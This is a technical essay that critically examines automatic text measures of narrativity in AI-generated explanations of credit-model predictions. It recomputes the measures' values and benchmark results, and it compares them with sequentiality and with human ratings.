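P(Austin) ≈ w₁ × P(Texas, given Dallas) × P(Austin, given Texas) + w₂ × P(Austin, by direct recall)

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the model relies on each route. Blocking "Texas" affects only the first route, so the right answer may keep some of its probability, and a drop in probability does not prove that the model used only that route. The researchers disturb one internal state at a time during an otherwise normal run because scrambling the word "Dallas" at the input would disrupt the whole path and hide what each later step contributed.

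A two-step story needs evidence about the particular answer it explains, even when the model reaches most similar answers in two steps. In the August 2026 test, the procedure missed the middle step in three questions. The researchers checked by hand and found the step in two of them. In the third, the simplified graph contained no sign of it, so nothing in the graph would have supported a claim that the model had first identified the state or country.

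## Seven measures of narrative form

All seven of Cedro and Martens's measures rely on counting words and estimating how predictable they are. A computer can do both, but it can't readily tell whether a text follows a real sequence of causes. Each of the four properties is based on a claim from the human sciences, which leads to a writing rule and at least one measure.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes had probability *p*, its *surprisal* is −ln *p*. This is zero for a token the model was certain of, and it grows as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over all N tokens:

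PPL = exp[(1/N) × Σ(−ln p)]

Suppose a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 0.69 and 2.08, the average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would also be 4 if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

Cedro and Martens calculate perplexity with Llama 3.1 8B. The loan narrative scores 15.10 and the loan description 4.65. The description is easier to predict because it repeats one sentence pattern five times. Cedro and Martens never use perplexity alone, because researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing, which would make the description the better text. They look at how perplexity changes when the text is rearranged or grows longer, or they combine it with word counts.

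The table lists the measures and their values for the two loan texts. The number *r* reflects how fast perplexity falls as a text goes on.

| Measure | Ingredients | More narrative if | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Structure Rate (CSR) | Rise in perplexity after shuffling | Higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Diversity-adjusted Context Progression Rate (DCPR) | *r*, distinct word pairs | Lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
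| Connectives-adjusted Context Progression Rate (CCPR) | *r*, connectives | Lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
| Cause-Effect-adjusted Context Progression Rate (CECPR) | *r*, cause-effect markers | Lower | 222.57 | Undefined |
| Fluency-Diversity Rate (FDR) | Distinct word pairs, perplexity | Higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Type-Token-adjusted Context Progression Rate (TTCPR) | *r*, different words | Lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
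| Verb-adjusted Context Progression Rate (VCPR) | *r*, verbs | Lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

The narrative scores better on all six measures that give both texts a value. The measures use different scales, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another text's score on the same measure.

### Continuous structure

The first property draws on Norris and colleagues, who require a narrative to connect its events, and on *deictic shift theory*, according to which readers place themselves at a point inside the story. Murray builds on this theory with the idea that readers expect continuity, so a jump without a signal makes reading harder. The writing rule is to use a clear arc and explicit connectives.

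Their most direct test of continuity is to shuffle the sentences:

CSR = (PPL shuffled − PPL ordered) / PPL ordered

After one random shuffle of the sentences, the narrative's perplexity rose from 15.10 to 22.89, so its CSR is 7.79/15.10 = 0.52. The description's perplexity rose from 4.65 to 6.49, which gives 1.84/4.65 = 0.40. Sentence order makes a bigger difference to the narrative, as Cedro and Martens expected.

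The gap is small, though, considering that the description's sentences can go in any order without losing information. The description probably scores as high as 0.40 largely because it numbers the features in order. After "the second most important feature", a language model assigns a higher probability to a sentence about the third, and shuffling breaks that sequence. The example also uses only one shuffled order per text, out of 720 possible orders for six sentences, so another shuffle could widen the gap or close it.

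In an appendix, Cedro and Martens warn that percentages exaggerate the effect of shuffling on texts with low perplexity, so they compare the plain differences instead. These are 7.79 for the narrative and 1.84 for the description, a much wider gap. But CSR is itself a relative change, and relative change is the better measure mathematically. The ratio of two perplexities depends only on how much the average surprisal rose, which was 0.42 per token for the narrative and 0.33 for the description. The plain difference also depends on the text's original perplexity, so it exaggerates the effect on texts that were already hard to predict.

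CSR picks up anything that makes sentences easier to predict in their original order, including pronouns, ordinal numbers and phrases such as "building on that shift". It doesn't measure why the order matters, so numbered assembly instructions could score well. The formula also has no check for a beginning, middle or end.

### The number behind five of the measures

The other measures of continuity use *r*, as do three measures of other properties. The idea is that a connected text becomes easier to predict as it goes on, because each sentence prepares for the next. Cedro and Martens compute the perplexity of the first sentence alone, then of the first two together, and so on to the end. They then fit a curve to these values:

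y = A × rˣ + C

Here *x* is the number of sentences so far and *y* is their perplexity. C is the curve's floor, since no amount of context makes ordinary prose fully predictable. A sets the size of the drop. The decay constant *r*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance to the floor that remains after each further sentence. A lower *r* means perplexity falls faster. With *r* = 0.15, each sentence removes 85% of the remaining distance.

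Cedro and Martens don't let C exceed the lowest perplexity they observed. A short text may end before its curve has flattened out, and without this limit the curve could seem to fall faster than that of a longer text of the same kind. For both loan texts, the best fit puts C at the limit.

| Sentences so far | Narrative: perplexity | Narrative: distance above 15.10 | Description: perplexity | Description: distance above 4.65 |
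|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.86 | 102.76 | 491.33 | 486.68 |
| 2 | 30.26 | 15.16 | 65.44 | 60.79 |
| 3 | 17.79 | 2.69 | 17.75 | 13.10 |
| 4 | 18.46 | 3.36 | 9.27 | 4.62 |
| 5 | 20.97 | 5.87 | 6.27 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 15.10 | 0 | 4.65 | 0 |

The fit gives *r* = 0.15 for the narrative and 0.13 for the description. Both values depend almost entirely on the first two rows (15.16/102.76 is 0.148 and 60.79/486.68 is 0.125), so the remaining four sentences of each text have little effect on the fit.

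This makes *r* sensitive to small details of the opening. The two texts begin with the same sentence, except that the narrative adds "for this applicant". Those three words are easy to predict, and they lower the sentence's average from 491.33 to 117.86. If the description had included them, its curve would have started about a quarter as high and fallen much more slowly to the second value. Its *r* would have been far higher, even though its structure would have been the same.

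The narrative's perplexity also rises in the middle, from 17.79 to 20.97, with the sentences on housing and on the car and the applicant's sex. These were harder for the model to predict than the text before them, although the measure is based on the assumption that narratives become easier to predict. The fitted curve can only fall, so it cannot reproduce this rise. It still accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the six values because the drop after the first sentence is so large. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the curve describes how the text develops.

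Perplexity can fall steadily even when the sentences don't build on one another. The perplexity at each step covers the whole text so far, including the opening, which is hard to predict because nothing before it indicates the topic. As the text grows, the opening has less weight in the average. If all sentences are the same length, and the first has an average surprisal of 4.8 and every later one 2.8, the running perplexity goes 122, 45, 32, 27, and keeps falling, although no sentence after the second is easier to predict than the one before.

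### Correcting for repetition and counting connectives

The description would count as the more narrative text if *r* were the only measure. Cedro and Martens attribute its faster fall to repetition and correct for this with the share of *distinct bigrams* (Dist₂), which is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the number of all such pairs. Dist₂ is 0.92 for the narrative and 0.62 for the description, where pairs such as "important feature" occur five times.

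DCPR = r / (Dist₂)²

This gives 0.15/0.92² = 0.18 for the narrative. For the description, these rounded figures give 0.13/0.62² = 0.34, and Cedro and Martens report 0.33. Squaring the share penalizes repetition more heavily, so a text with half the diversity gets four times the score if *r* is the same.

DCPR thus measures an early fall in perplexity combined with little repetition. The original concept was several threads that run through a text and connect its events. A text that changed the subject in every sentence would repeat very little, so it could score well without any threads if its first sentence was the most surprising.

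The third measure of continuity replaces word pairs with connectives. The connectives ratio, CR, is the number of connectives divided by the number of words:

CCPR = r / CR²

Cedro and Martens find connectives using a 149-entry dictionary from *Constructing a Lexicon of English Discourse Connectives*. Das, Scheffler and colleagues (2018) compiled it from two annotated collections of text and a list of phrases from earlier research. The ratio is 0.096 for the narrative and 0.071 for the description, and the final scores are 16.55 and 25.10.

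Excluding numerals, the narrative has 115 words and the description has 70, so these ratios correspond to eleven connectives in the narrative and five in the description. The description's five are surprising, because nothing joins its sentences. The count most likely includes "with", since each of the five sentences about a feature contains the phrase "with a SHAP contribution of". Das and colleagues define a connective as an expression that relates two propositions, events, states or processes, and "with" doesn't do that here. Their dictionary marks words that also have other uses, but a simple search for matching words can't tell the uses apart. The narrative's total is probably inflated too, since the narrative contains only about half a dozen clear connectives, along with several uses of "as" in phrases like "as a renter".

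The count also misses some links. Das and colleagues leave a phrase out of the dictionary if a writer can freely vary it. They exclude "for this reason", for example, because one could also write "for this excellent reason". The same test would exclude "against this starting point" and "building on that shift", which make most of the connections in the loan narrative.

More fundamentally, CCPR improves with the density of connectives, but in the theory behind it, connectives are needed where the text would otherwise seem to jump. Murray found that signals of contrast help most, yet CCPR weights "but" and "also" equally. Cain and Nash write that *appropriate* connectives help readers, but a misplaced one improves CCPR just as much.

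It is also unclear whether connectives are typical of narrative. To support their choice, Cedro and Martens quote a sentence from *Coh-metrix* (Graesser, McNamara and Kulikowich, 2011) on why connectives are an important category. They insert "for the narrative text" in square brackets, but the original sentence is about texts in general. Graesser and colleagues used the Coh-Metrix program, which scores texts on many features of language, to analyse 37,520 passages of the kind that American pupils read at school. Informational passages tended to have *more* cohesion between sentences than narratives. The researchers suggest that writers add such links to make up for unfamiliar subject matter. An explanation of a credit model also has unfamiliar subject matter, so connectives may well help its readers, but they would not make it a narrative.

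### Cause-effect mechanisms

The second property is based on Salmon's condition of causal relevance and Simon's contrast between description and explanation. The rule is to state explicitly which causes and effects were involved.

For the measure, Cedro and Martens drew up a list of 19 expressions, including "because", "due to", "hence", "since" and "thus". They took them from the dictionary of connectives and from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts with annotated relations between clauses and sentences. The cause-effect ratio, CER, is the number of these markers divided by the number of words:

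CECPR = r / CER²

Cedro and Martens write that the narrative contains a single marker, "as a result", but they report a ratio of 0.026. One marker in 115 words would give 0.009. Their list also includes "in turn" and "therefore", which both appear in the narrative. Three markers in 115 words give 0.026, so the reported ratio is right and the count of one is wrong. With the unrounded *r*, the score is 222.57.

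The score depends heavily on this count because of the square:

| Markers counted in the narrative | CER | CECPR |
|---|---|---|
| "As a result" only | 0.009 | about 2,000 |
| "As a result" and "therefore" | 0.017 | about 500 |
| All three, with "in turn" | 0.026 | 222.57 |

The middle row is arguably the fairest. "In turn" can introduce an effect, but in the loan narrative it introduces the car and the applicant's sex, which "add smaller effects". Nothing earlier in the text causes these effects. *GDTB* (2024), which covers the automatic detection of relations between stretches of text, points out a similar problem with "since", which is also on the list of markers and can express either cause or time.

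The description contains none of the 19 markers, so its ratio is zero, and the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Cedro and Martens argue that the missing score correctly signals that a text without causal markers gives no account of cause and effect. But the description does make a causal claim through a noun when it states each feature's "contribution" to the prediction. The narrative expresses most of its causal content in verbs, such as "pushes", "pulls" and "outweigh", which don't affect the CECPR either.

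Writers often leave such relations unmarked. Das and colleagues report that connectives and similar markers signal only about 18% of the relations between parts of a text in one of the two collections behind the dictionary. Readers work out the rest from content, grammar or layout. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual* covers these implicit relations separately from explicit connectives. Human annotators supply the connective that best fits each implicit relation. A measure based on this procedure could detect causal claims in both loan texts, but a person or a capable language model would have to read the texts.

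Counting also makes the measure easy to satisfy. Suppose the last sentence of the description began "Therefore, the fifth most important feature is Sex". The "therefore" would make no sense, since the other features don't cause sex to be in fifth place. But the description would have one marker in 71 words and, if *r* stayed the same, a score of about 650. That is better than the roughly 2,000 the narrative would get with a single marker, because the description is shorter.

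CECPR counts certain words that often introduce a cause or an effect. Salmon required that the factors actually make a difference to the outcome, which a word count can't establish. The measure also can't distinguish a chain of causes from several independent causes of one result. Its support as a sign of narrative style is doubtful too. In the school passages that Graesser and colleagues analysed, language-arts texts, which were mostly stories, had about as many causal and goal-related connectives as social-studies texts, and science texts had only slightly fewer.

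### Linguistic fluency

Cedro and Martens take their third property from the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, who wrote in 1991 that habitual use of a narrative pattern should make it easier for writers to compose narratives fluently. In *Competition for working memory among writing processes* (2001), Kellogg had college students write narrative, descriptive and persuasive texts while responding to sounds. The faster they responded, the more attention they presumably had to spare. The results fitted the idea that planning a story takes less effort because people have so much practice at it.

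A language model has no such effort to save, so what matters for an explanation is whether people find it easy to read. There is separate evidence on this, since Graesser and colleagues report that narratives are easier to read and remember than informational texts, even when the topics and vocabulary are equally familiar. The writing rule asks for prose that doesn't read like a list, and the measure combines distinct word pairs with perplexity:

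FDR = (Dist₂)² / ln(PPL)

The logarithm turns perplexity back into average surprisal, which is 2.71 for the narrative and 1.54 for the description. The narrative scores 0.92²/2.71 = 0.31 and the description 0.62²/1.54 = 0.25. A text scores well if it is predictable without being repetitive. Gibberish would repeat few pairs, but its high perplexity would lower its score. An endlessly repeated phrase would score poorly despite its low perplexity because it has few distinct pairs.

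In the loan example, the two ingredients pull in opposite directions. The narrative is less repetitive and the description is more predictable, so the result depends on how the formula weighs them:

| Version of the formula | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|
| (Dist₂)² / ln(PPL), as published | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Dist₂ / ln(PPL), without the square | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| (Dist₂)² / PPL, without the logarithm | 0.06 | 0.08 |

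The narrative scores as more fluent only when the measure includes both the square and the logarithm. Cedro and Martens use the square to penalise repetitive texts more heavily and the logarithm to keep perplexity from dominating the other term. Both choices are sensible, but neither is based on data about which texts people find fluent. The result therefore depends on a decision about how much repetition should count.

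FDR doesn't account for the reader or the writer. Predictable, varied prose can still be hard to follow if its sentences are long or its terms are unfamiliar. Perplexity reflects these difficulties only for a language model, which has been trained on far more text than any loan applicant has read.

### Lexical diversity

The fourth property concerns vocabulary. Cedro and Martens cite Graesser and colleagues, who link varied vocabulary to cohesion and state that verbs are more common in narratives than in informational texts. The rule is therefore to use varied words and active verbs.

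The *type-token ratio*, TTR, is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words:

TTCPR = r / TTR²

The description uses 28 different words in a text of 70, a ratio of 0.40, and the narrative uses about 74 in 115, a ratio of 0.64. The description scores 0.80 and the narrative 0.37, the widest relative gap on any measure that gives both texts a value. The real difference in variety is probably wider, because the narrative is the longer text and longer texts tend to have lower type-token ratios, as common words such as "the" recur. Coh-Metrix includes versions of the ratio that correct for length, but TTCPR doesn't.

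Cedro and Martens write that varied vocabulary builds cohesion. Graesser and colleagues, whom they cite, say only that a text with more distinct words contains more new words, which need to be integrated into what came before. That sounds more like extra work for the reader. Coh-Metrix also has a measure of cohesion that rises when neighbouring sentences share words, and the description is very cohesive by that measure.

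Verbs have better support. In the analysis of school passages, narratives had more main verbs, and more words for intentional actions and events. Cedro and Martens measure this with the verb ratio, VR, which is the proportion of words that are verbs:

VCPR = r / VR²

The ratio is 0.104 for the narrative, or about twelve verbs in 115 words, and 0.086 for the description, or six in 70. The resulting scores are 13.87 and 17.58, a fairly small difference in the narrative's favor. But five of the description's six verbs are "is", and the sixth is "predicts", while the narrative uses verbs such as "pushes", "pulls", "softens" and "outweigh". The rule on active verbs is about this contrast, but the measure misses it because it weights every verb equally. A version that excluded "is" would separate the texts much more clearly, though it would still count action verbs that report no event, such as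 "pulls".

Graesser and colleagues also treat narrativity as a matter of degree, but their scale combines 17 features that tend to occur together, including pronouns, short and familiar words, simple sentences and verbs of intentional action. In their account, a narrative text conveys a story, a procedure or a series of episodes in which living beings act. Of these features, only verbs appear in the seven measures.

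Repetition, by contrast, counts against a text on three measures. It lowers the share of distinct word pairs, which is used in DCPR and FDR, and the type-token ratio, which is used in TTCPR. Three of the four properties (structure, fluency and vocabulary) therefore depend partly on how much a text repeats itself. The loan narrative first mentions that the credit amount pushes toward bad risk, then calls this effect "the initial financial concern" and later "the earlier negative signal". Readers have to work out that all three phrases refer to the same effect. Using one name throughout would make the explanation easier to follow, but the repeated words would tend to worsen all three scores.

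## Whether the measures detect narrative

The loan narrative scores better than the loan description, but one pair of texts can't show that the measures work in general. Cedro and Martens therefore ran a benchmark in which seven text generators each explained 30 cases from each of six datasets, for a total of 1,260 texts. They concluded that their measures separate narratives from descriptions more reliably than older text statistics do. Their tables support a weaker conclusion, because most of the significant differences are between texts of several sentences and one-sentence texts, and the measure that best separates the remaining texts detects templates.

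### The benchmark

The datasets cover reoffending, credit, strokes, diabetes, football matches and school performance, and range from 128 to 6,172 cases. For each dataset, Cedro and Martens trained a random forest, picked 30 test cases and calculated their SHAP values. They gave the same values to all seven generators. They used GPT-4.1 to write the texts for the five generators that use a language model, and Llama 3.1 8B to calculate the perplexities.

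| Generator | How it produces a text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | Fills in a template | One |
| Templated Explanation | Fills in the same template, with a full stop after each feature | Several |
| Explingo | Imitates hand-written samples | One |
| Explingo Zero-Shot | Works without samples | Several |
| Explingo Narratives | Adds the four writing rules to Explingo's instructions | Several |
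| XAIstories | Follows a prompt that asks for a story | Several |
| XAIstories Narratives | Adds the four writing rules to that prompt | Several |

The benchmark also includes five older statistics: perplexity, the share of distinct word pairs, the type-token ratio, the verb ratio and the density of connectives. For each of the twelve measures, Cedro and Martens ranked the generators from 1 to 7 on each dataset and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test showed that the average ranks differed more than chance would explain for every measure except the density of connectives.

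To find out which generators differed, they used the Nemenyi test. It counts two generators as different if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference:

CD = q × √[k(k + 1) / 6N]

Here *k* is the number of generators, *N* is the number of datasets, and *q* is a constant that corrects for multiple comparisons. With k = 7, N = 6 and q = 2.95, the critical difference is 3.68. This is large on a scale from 1 to 7, so the test misses many real differences, as Cedro and Martens acknowledge.

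Cedro and Martens report that XAIstories differs significantly from TalkToModel on five of the seven new measures, while the older statistics give scattered results. The two versions of XAIstories rank best on average across the new measures. The writing rules seem to help Explingo, because Explingo Narratives differs significantly from the original on the Continuous Structure Rate (p = 0.007). The rules make no significant difference to XAIstories, and Cedro and Martens attribute this to its original prompt, which already asks for a story.

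### Texts without a score

TalkToModel and Explingo each write a single sentence, which has no sentence order to shuffle and gives no series of perplexities to fit a curve to. Six of the seven measures therefore can't score it. Cedro and Martens gave such texts the lowest rank, so both generators finished last on those six measures regardless of what their sentences said.

This rule accounts for most of the results. The seven new measures yield 23 significant differences between pairs of generators, and in 18 of them one generator had no score. The other five all concern the Fluency-Diversity Rate, which works on a single sentence.

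The oddest result is the comparison of TalkToModel with Templated Explanation. The two use nearly the same words and differ mainly in whether commas or full stops separate the features, which isn't enough to turn a list into a narrative. The printed loan example of Templated Explanation also leaves out the applicant's sex. Yet the two differ significantly on the measures based on connectives and verbs, with p = 0.006 for both, which is stronger evidence than either measure gives for any story.

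The apparent effect of the rules on Explingo has the same cause. The original had no Continuous Structure Rate, so any generator that wrote several sentences would have ranked above it. Explingo Zero-Shot is a fairer comparison because it also writes several sentences but doesn't receive the rules. The version with the rules doesn't differ significantly from it on any measure. Its Continuous Structure Rate is better on the credit data (0.27 against 0.19) and worse on the reoffending data (0.26 against 0.31).

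The rules affected XAIstories more than the test suggests. Although the rules ask for explicit connectives, the measure based on connectives got worse on five of the six datasets. On the stroke and student data, the density of connectives rose slightly, but this gain was outweighed by a slower fall in perplexity over the course of the text. The Diversity-adjusted Context Progression Rate also got worse on five datasets. Six datasets are too few to prove that the rules did harm, but the results don't show that they worked as intended.

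### Templates against stories

The benchmark's best test of the measures is the comparison between Templated Explanation and XAIstories, since both produce several sentences and one is clearly a list. Only the Fluency-Diversity Rate differs significantly between them (p = 0.012). No new measure differs significantly between Templated Explanation and XAIstories Narratives.

Cedro and Martens write that their measures give template-based methods worse scores across datasets. The scores for the German Credit data, from which the loan example comes, show otherwise:

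| Measure | More narrative if | Template | XAIstories | More narrative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Structure Rate | Higher | 0.18 | 0.21 | XAIstories |
| Fluency-Diversity Rate | Higher | 0.25 | 0.42 | XAIstories |
| Diversity-adjusted rate | Lower | 0.38 | 0.41 | Template |
| Connectives-adjusted rate | Lower | 42.17 | 47.12 | Template |
| Type-Token-adjusted rate | Lower | 0.89 | 0.94 | Template |
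| Verb-adjusted rate | Lower | 8.93 | 15.52 | Template |
| Cause-Effect-adjusted rate | Lower | No score | 110,339 | XAIstories, by rule |

The template scores as a better narrative than XAIstories on four of the seven measures because its *r* is lower. The faster perplexity falls, the lower *r* is, and a language model can easily predict templated sentences once it has seen one. Working backwards from the averages gives an *r* of about 0.14 for the template and 0.38 for XAIstories. XAIstories uses 50% more connectives per word, which improves its score by a factor of about 2.3 after squaring, but the template's lower *r* improves its score by a factor of about 2.7.

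The same problem appears in the other datasets. In the reoffending, credit and stroke datasets, templates beat all four multi-sentence language-model generators on both the connective and verb measures. In the student dataset, they do so only on the connective measure. Templates have an average rank of 1.5 on both measures, the best of any generator.

A fairer test would leave out the two generators that lack scores. With five generators, the critical difference in average rank falls to about 2.5, so smaller differences would be significant. On the Diversity-adjusted rate, XAIstories would have an average rank of 1.3 and templates 4.2, a significant difference in the expected direction. But on the connective measure, contrary to expectation, templates would rank significantly above both Explingo Zero-Shot (4.2) and Explingo Narratives (4.7).

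The Fluency-Diversity Rate does better than the other measures, with templates scoring between 0.20 and 0.27 and XAIstories between 0.37 and 0.46. However, the original Explingo also scores fairly high, although Cedro and Martens class its single sentences as descriptions. It scores 0.32 on the reoffending data and 0.44 on the diabetes data, and doesn't differ significantly from XAIstories on this measure. The Fluency-Diversity Rate therefore seems to detect repetitive wording more than a lack of narrative. One of its two components, the share of distinct word pairs, separates templates from XAIstories Narratives on its own (p = 0.035).

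For further evidence, Cedro and Martens shuffled the sentences in the texts, reversed their order, and removed one at a time. Perplexity rose more for the stories than for the templates. On the student data, reversing the templates even lowered it, as one would expect of a list whose order doesn't matter.

As with the loan texts, the size of the gap depends on whether the rise in perplexity after shuffling is relative or absolute. On the credit data, the relative rise is 0.18 for templates and 0.21 for XAIstories, so the two look almost equally dependent on order. Multiplying by their original perplexities of 4.48 and 9.37 gives absolute rises of about 0.8 and 2.0, which make XAIstories look much more dependent on order.

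The curve's close fit doesn't establish that *r* reflects genuine progression. Cedro and Martens argue that it does, reporting that the curve accounts for at least 98% of the variation in every case. But the curve has three adjustable parameters, and a five-sentence text supplies only five points. The curve also fits the templates at least as well as the stories, accounting for 100% of the templates' variation, after rounding, on all six datasets.

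### A text that explains nothing

Cedro and Martens wrote a six-sentence text with no explanatory content to show the weakness of the older statistics. It mentions no feature of any case and includes statements such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". Yet it has more distinct word pairs, verbs and connectives in proportion to its length than the loan narrative. Cedro and Martens conclude that better measures are needed, but they don't report how the text scores on their own measures.

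Some of those scores follow from the reported figures. The share of distinct word pairs is 0.94 and the perplexity is 17.37, so the Fluency-Diversity Rate is 0.94²/ln(17.37) = 0.31. The loan narrative also scores 0.31.

The text has 64 words and seven of the 19 cause-effect markers: "therefore", "because", "as a result", "since", "consequently", "so" and "thus". Its cause-effect ratio is 7/64, or 0.109. The score is *r* divided by the square of this ratio, which is 83.6 × *r*. Since *r* is always below 1, the score must be below 84. The loan narrative scores 222.57, and lower is better, so the measure of cause and effect gives this text a better score than the loan narrative, even though nothing in the text causes anything else.

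Four more measures depend on the text's *r*, which Cedro and Martens don't give. But one can calculate how low it would have to be for the meaningless text to win:

| Measure | Score of the meaningless text | Loan narrative | Meaningless text wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-Effect-adjusted rate | 83.6 × *r* | 222.57 | Always |
| Verb-adjusted rate | 27.7 × *r* | 13.87 | *r* is below 0.50 |
| Connectives-adjusted rate | 59.2 × *r* | 16.55 | *r* is below 0.28 |
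| Diversity-adjusted rate | 1.13 × *r* | 0.18 | *r* is below 0.16 |
| Type-Token-adjusted rate | 2.97 × *r* | 0.37 | *r* is below 0.12 |

If perplexity fell as fast as it does in the loan narrative, where *r* is 0.15, the meaningless text would score better on four of these five measures. Calculating the Continuous Structure Rate would require shuffling the sentences and rerunning the language model.

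The benchmark's real explanations do much worse on cause and effect. The versions of the loan explanation by XAIstories, XAIstories Narratives and Explingo Narratives contain none of the 19 markers, although the prompts for the last two ask for explicit causes and effects. They express causes with other words, such as "led to", "shaped" and "contributed". By Cedro and Martens's reasoning, a text without markers gives no account of cause and effect, so their own examples of narratives would give none.

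Many XAIstories texts probably have no marker at all. The XAIstories text for the loan has about 184 words, and a text of that length with just one marker couldn't score worse than 184², or 33,856. XAIstories' average scores are worse than that, at 110,339 on the credit data and 299,401 on the student data.

### Measures with other evidence behind them

Earlier researchers had tried to measure narrative, and some checked their measures against texts whose type was known or against people's ratings. In Coh-Metrix, Graesser and colleagues treat narrativity as one of five factors that account for most of the variation among the school texts they analysed. The others are word concreteness, simple syntax, *referential cohesion* (how much sentences share words and ideas) and *causal cohesion*.

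Separating causal cohesion from narrativity matters because Cedro and Martens treat cohesion and cause-effect wording as signs of narrative. An AI explanation could become more causally cohesive without becoming more narrative, and presenting all seven scores as measures of narrativity would hide this.

The closest relative of the Antwerp measures is *sequentiality*. Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, used it to measure how well a story flows. For each sentence, a language model calculates the average surprisal per token twice:

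sequentiality = surprisal given the topic − surprisal given the topic and all earlier sentences

High sequentiality means that the earlier sentences make the next one much easier to predict. Sap and colleagues applied the measure to 6,854 short stories. Some people wrote about something that had recently happened to them and summarised it, and some of them retold their story months later. Others invented a story from one of the summaries. Sequentiality was higher in invented stories than in remembered ones, and higher in retold stories than in fresh ones. They interpreted this to mean that invented stories follow familiar patterns, while remembered ones include details that don't fit those patterns.

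Groups of eight people also marked the events in 240 of the stories. Sentences about major events had lower sequentiality than sentences without events. This is a problem for any measure that treats growing predictability as a sign of narrative, because a story may be least predictable where something important happens.

Later work found a flaw in the measure. Sunny, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *From Stories to Statistics*, repeated the analysis on 2,395 pairs of remembered and invented stories. With Llama 3.1, the average surprisals were:

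| | Given the topic | Given topic and earlier sentences | Sequentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 3.39 | 2.48 | 0.90 |
| Remembered | 3.12 | 2.46 | 0.66 |

The earlier sentences help almost equally in the end, since both kinds of story reach a surprisal of about 2.5. The difference comes from the first column. The people who remembered the events had also written the summaries, so the summaries naturally predicted their own stories better. When Sunny and colleagues had a language model write the summaries, the result depended on which story it summarised:

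| Source of the topic | Story with higher sequentiality | Size of the difference (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| The person who remembered the events | Invented | 0.57 |
| Language model, from the remembered story | Invented | 0.37 |
| Language model, from either story at random | Invented | 0.13 |
| Language model, from the invented story | Remembered | 0.10 |

They then ran a test that the Antwerp measures still need. They had a language model write some stories with good flow and some with poor flow, and checked by hand that the stories fitted their labels. The good stories got lower sequentiality than the poor ones, when they should have got higher. The second half of the formula, the surprisal given the topic and earlier sentences, ranked the stories correctly on its own, but the first half cancelled this out. The error was visible only because the quality of the stories was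 already known.

Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar (2025), in *Context is Enough*, then compared that second half, the contextual measure, with human ratings of student essays. It matched the ratings for organisation and cohesion better than the full formula. A language model given the scoring guidelines predicted the ratings better still, and the best results came from combining the contextual measure with simple statistics such as word count. But the contextual measure improved predictions for every trait, including those unrelated to flow, so it may partly reflect good writing in general. Because the texts were essays, a match with the organisation ratings is no evidence that the measure detects narrative.

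Piper, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the original result in *Fiction Flows*, but it shrank when they set up the measure in other ways. They also found that published fiction had consistently higher sequentiality than factual genres when they used only the preceding context, and standard measures of coherence didn't fully explain the gap. Predictability may therefore carry some information about narrative, though it isn't yet clear what.

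Cedro and Martens decided against sequentiality because it needs a summary of the story, which a new explanation of a prediction doesn't have. The version of sequentiality without a topic needs neither a summary nor a fitted curve, and it would be a natural baseline for their own measures.

### Human ratings

A more direct approach is to ask people how narrative a text is. Piper and Bagga's scheme does this with ratings for agency, event sequencing and world building. It has also worked on argumentative texts, which resemble explanations more closely than novels do. In *ARGUS* (2026), three annotators rated such texts on the same three dimensions and typically differed by less than half a point.

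Language models can do much of the rating. Liu and colleagues used two recent models whose ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.83 or higher. Piper and Bagga found that classifiers trained for the task did better on their own dataset, but that language models generalised better to other texts and fitted better with the idea that narrativity is a matter of degree. Language models could rate all 1,260 texts in the benchmark at little cost, with people checking a sample. If the Antwerp measures work, their scores should correlate with these ratings.

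Even a high correlation would not be enough to show that a measure detects narrative. Liu and colleagues also looked for activity inside language models that rises with the narrativity of a text. In Google's Gemma, one of the strongest correlations they mention, 0.86, came from a component that responds to punctuation and the ends of sentences. Stories differ from other texts in many superficial ways, so a component can separate them by detecting little more than full stops.

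The correlations were much weaker within a single genre. For the selected components, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 among fables, which hardly vary in narrativity, and from 0.34 to 0.45 among historical texts. Explanations of predictions are also a single genre. Cedro and Martens need a measure that separates one loan explanation from another, and one that separates novels from contracts may fail to do this.

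Even if the ratings were accurate, more narrative explanations might not be better. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which language models' invented answers were more narrative than their factually correct ones. A developer who chose the most narrative of several explanations might therefore choose the one with the most invented content.

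### Texts for testing a measure

Cedro and Martens acknowledge that they relied on automatic measures rather than large-scale human assessment. They suggest user studies and comparisons with collections of stories. An easier first step would be to write pairs of texts that differ in only one way and for which the right result is known in advance.

| Change to the text | What a valid measure should do | What the current measures do |
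|---|---|---|
| Add "therefore" to each item of a list | Give no better score | The cause-effect score improves greatly |
| Swap a cause and its effect | Give a worse cause-effect score | Word counts stay the same |
| Tell a causal story without causal connectives | Give a good cause-effect score | The cause-effect measure has no score |
| Replace commas between clauses with full stops | Change little | Six measures go from no score to a score |

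An extreme case of the first change would be to put "therefore" in front of each of the loan description's five sentences about features. If *r* stayed at 0.13, the description's cause-effect score would be 0.13/(5/75)², or about 29, compared with 222.57 for the narrative.

An example of the second change is turning "The power failed because the branch fell" into "The branch fell because the power failed". Both sentences have the same seven words and one marker, so every ratio in the seven formulas is the same. Only perplexity could distinguish them, if the language model assigned the second sentence a lower probability. That might happen with branches and power lines, which are common in the model's training data, but it is less likely with the internal behaviour of one random forest, which the training data doesn't cover.

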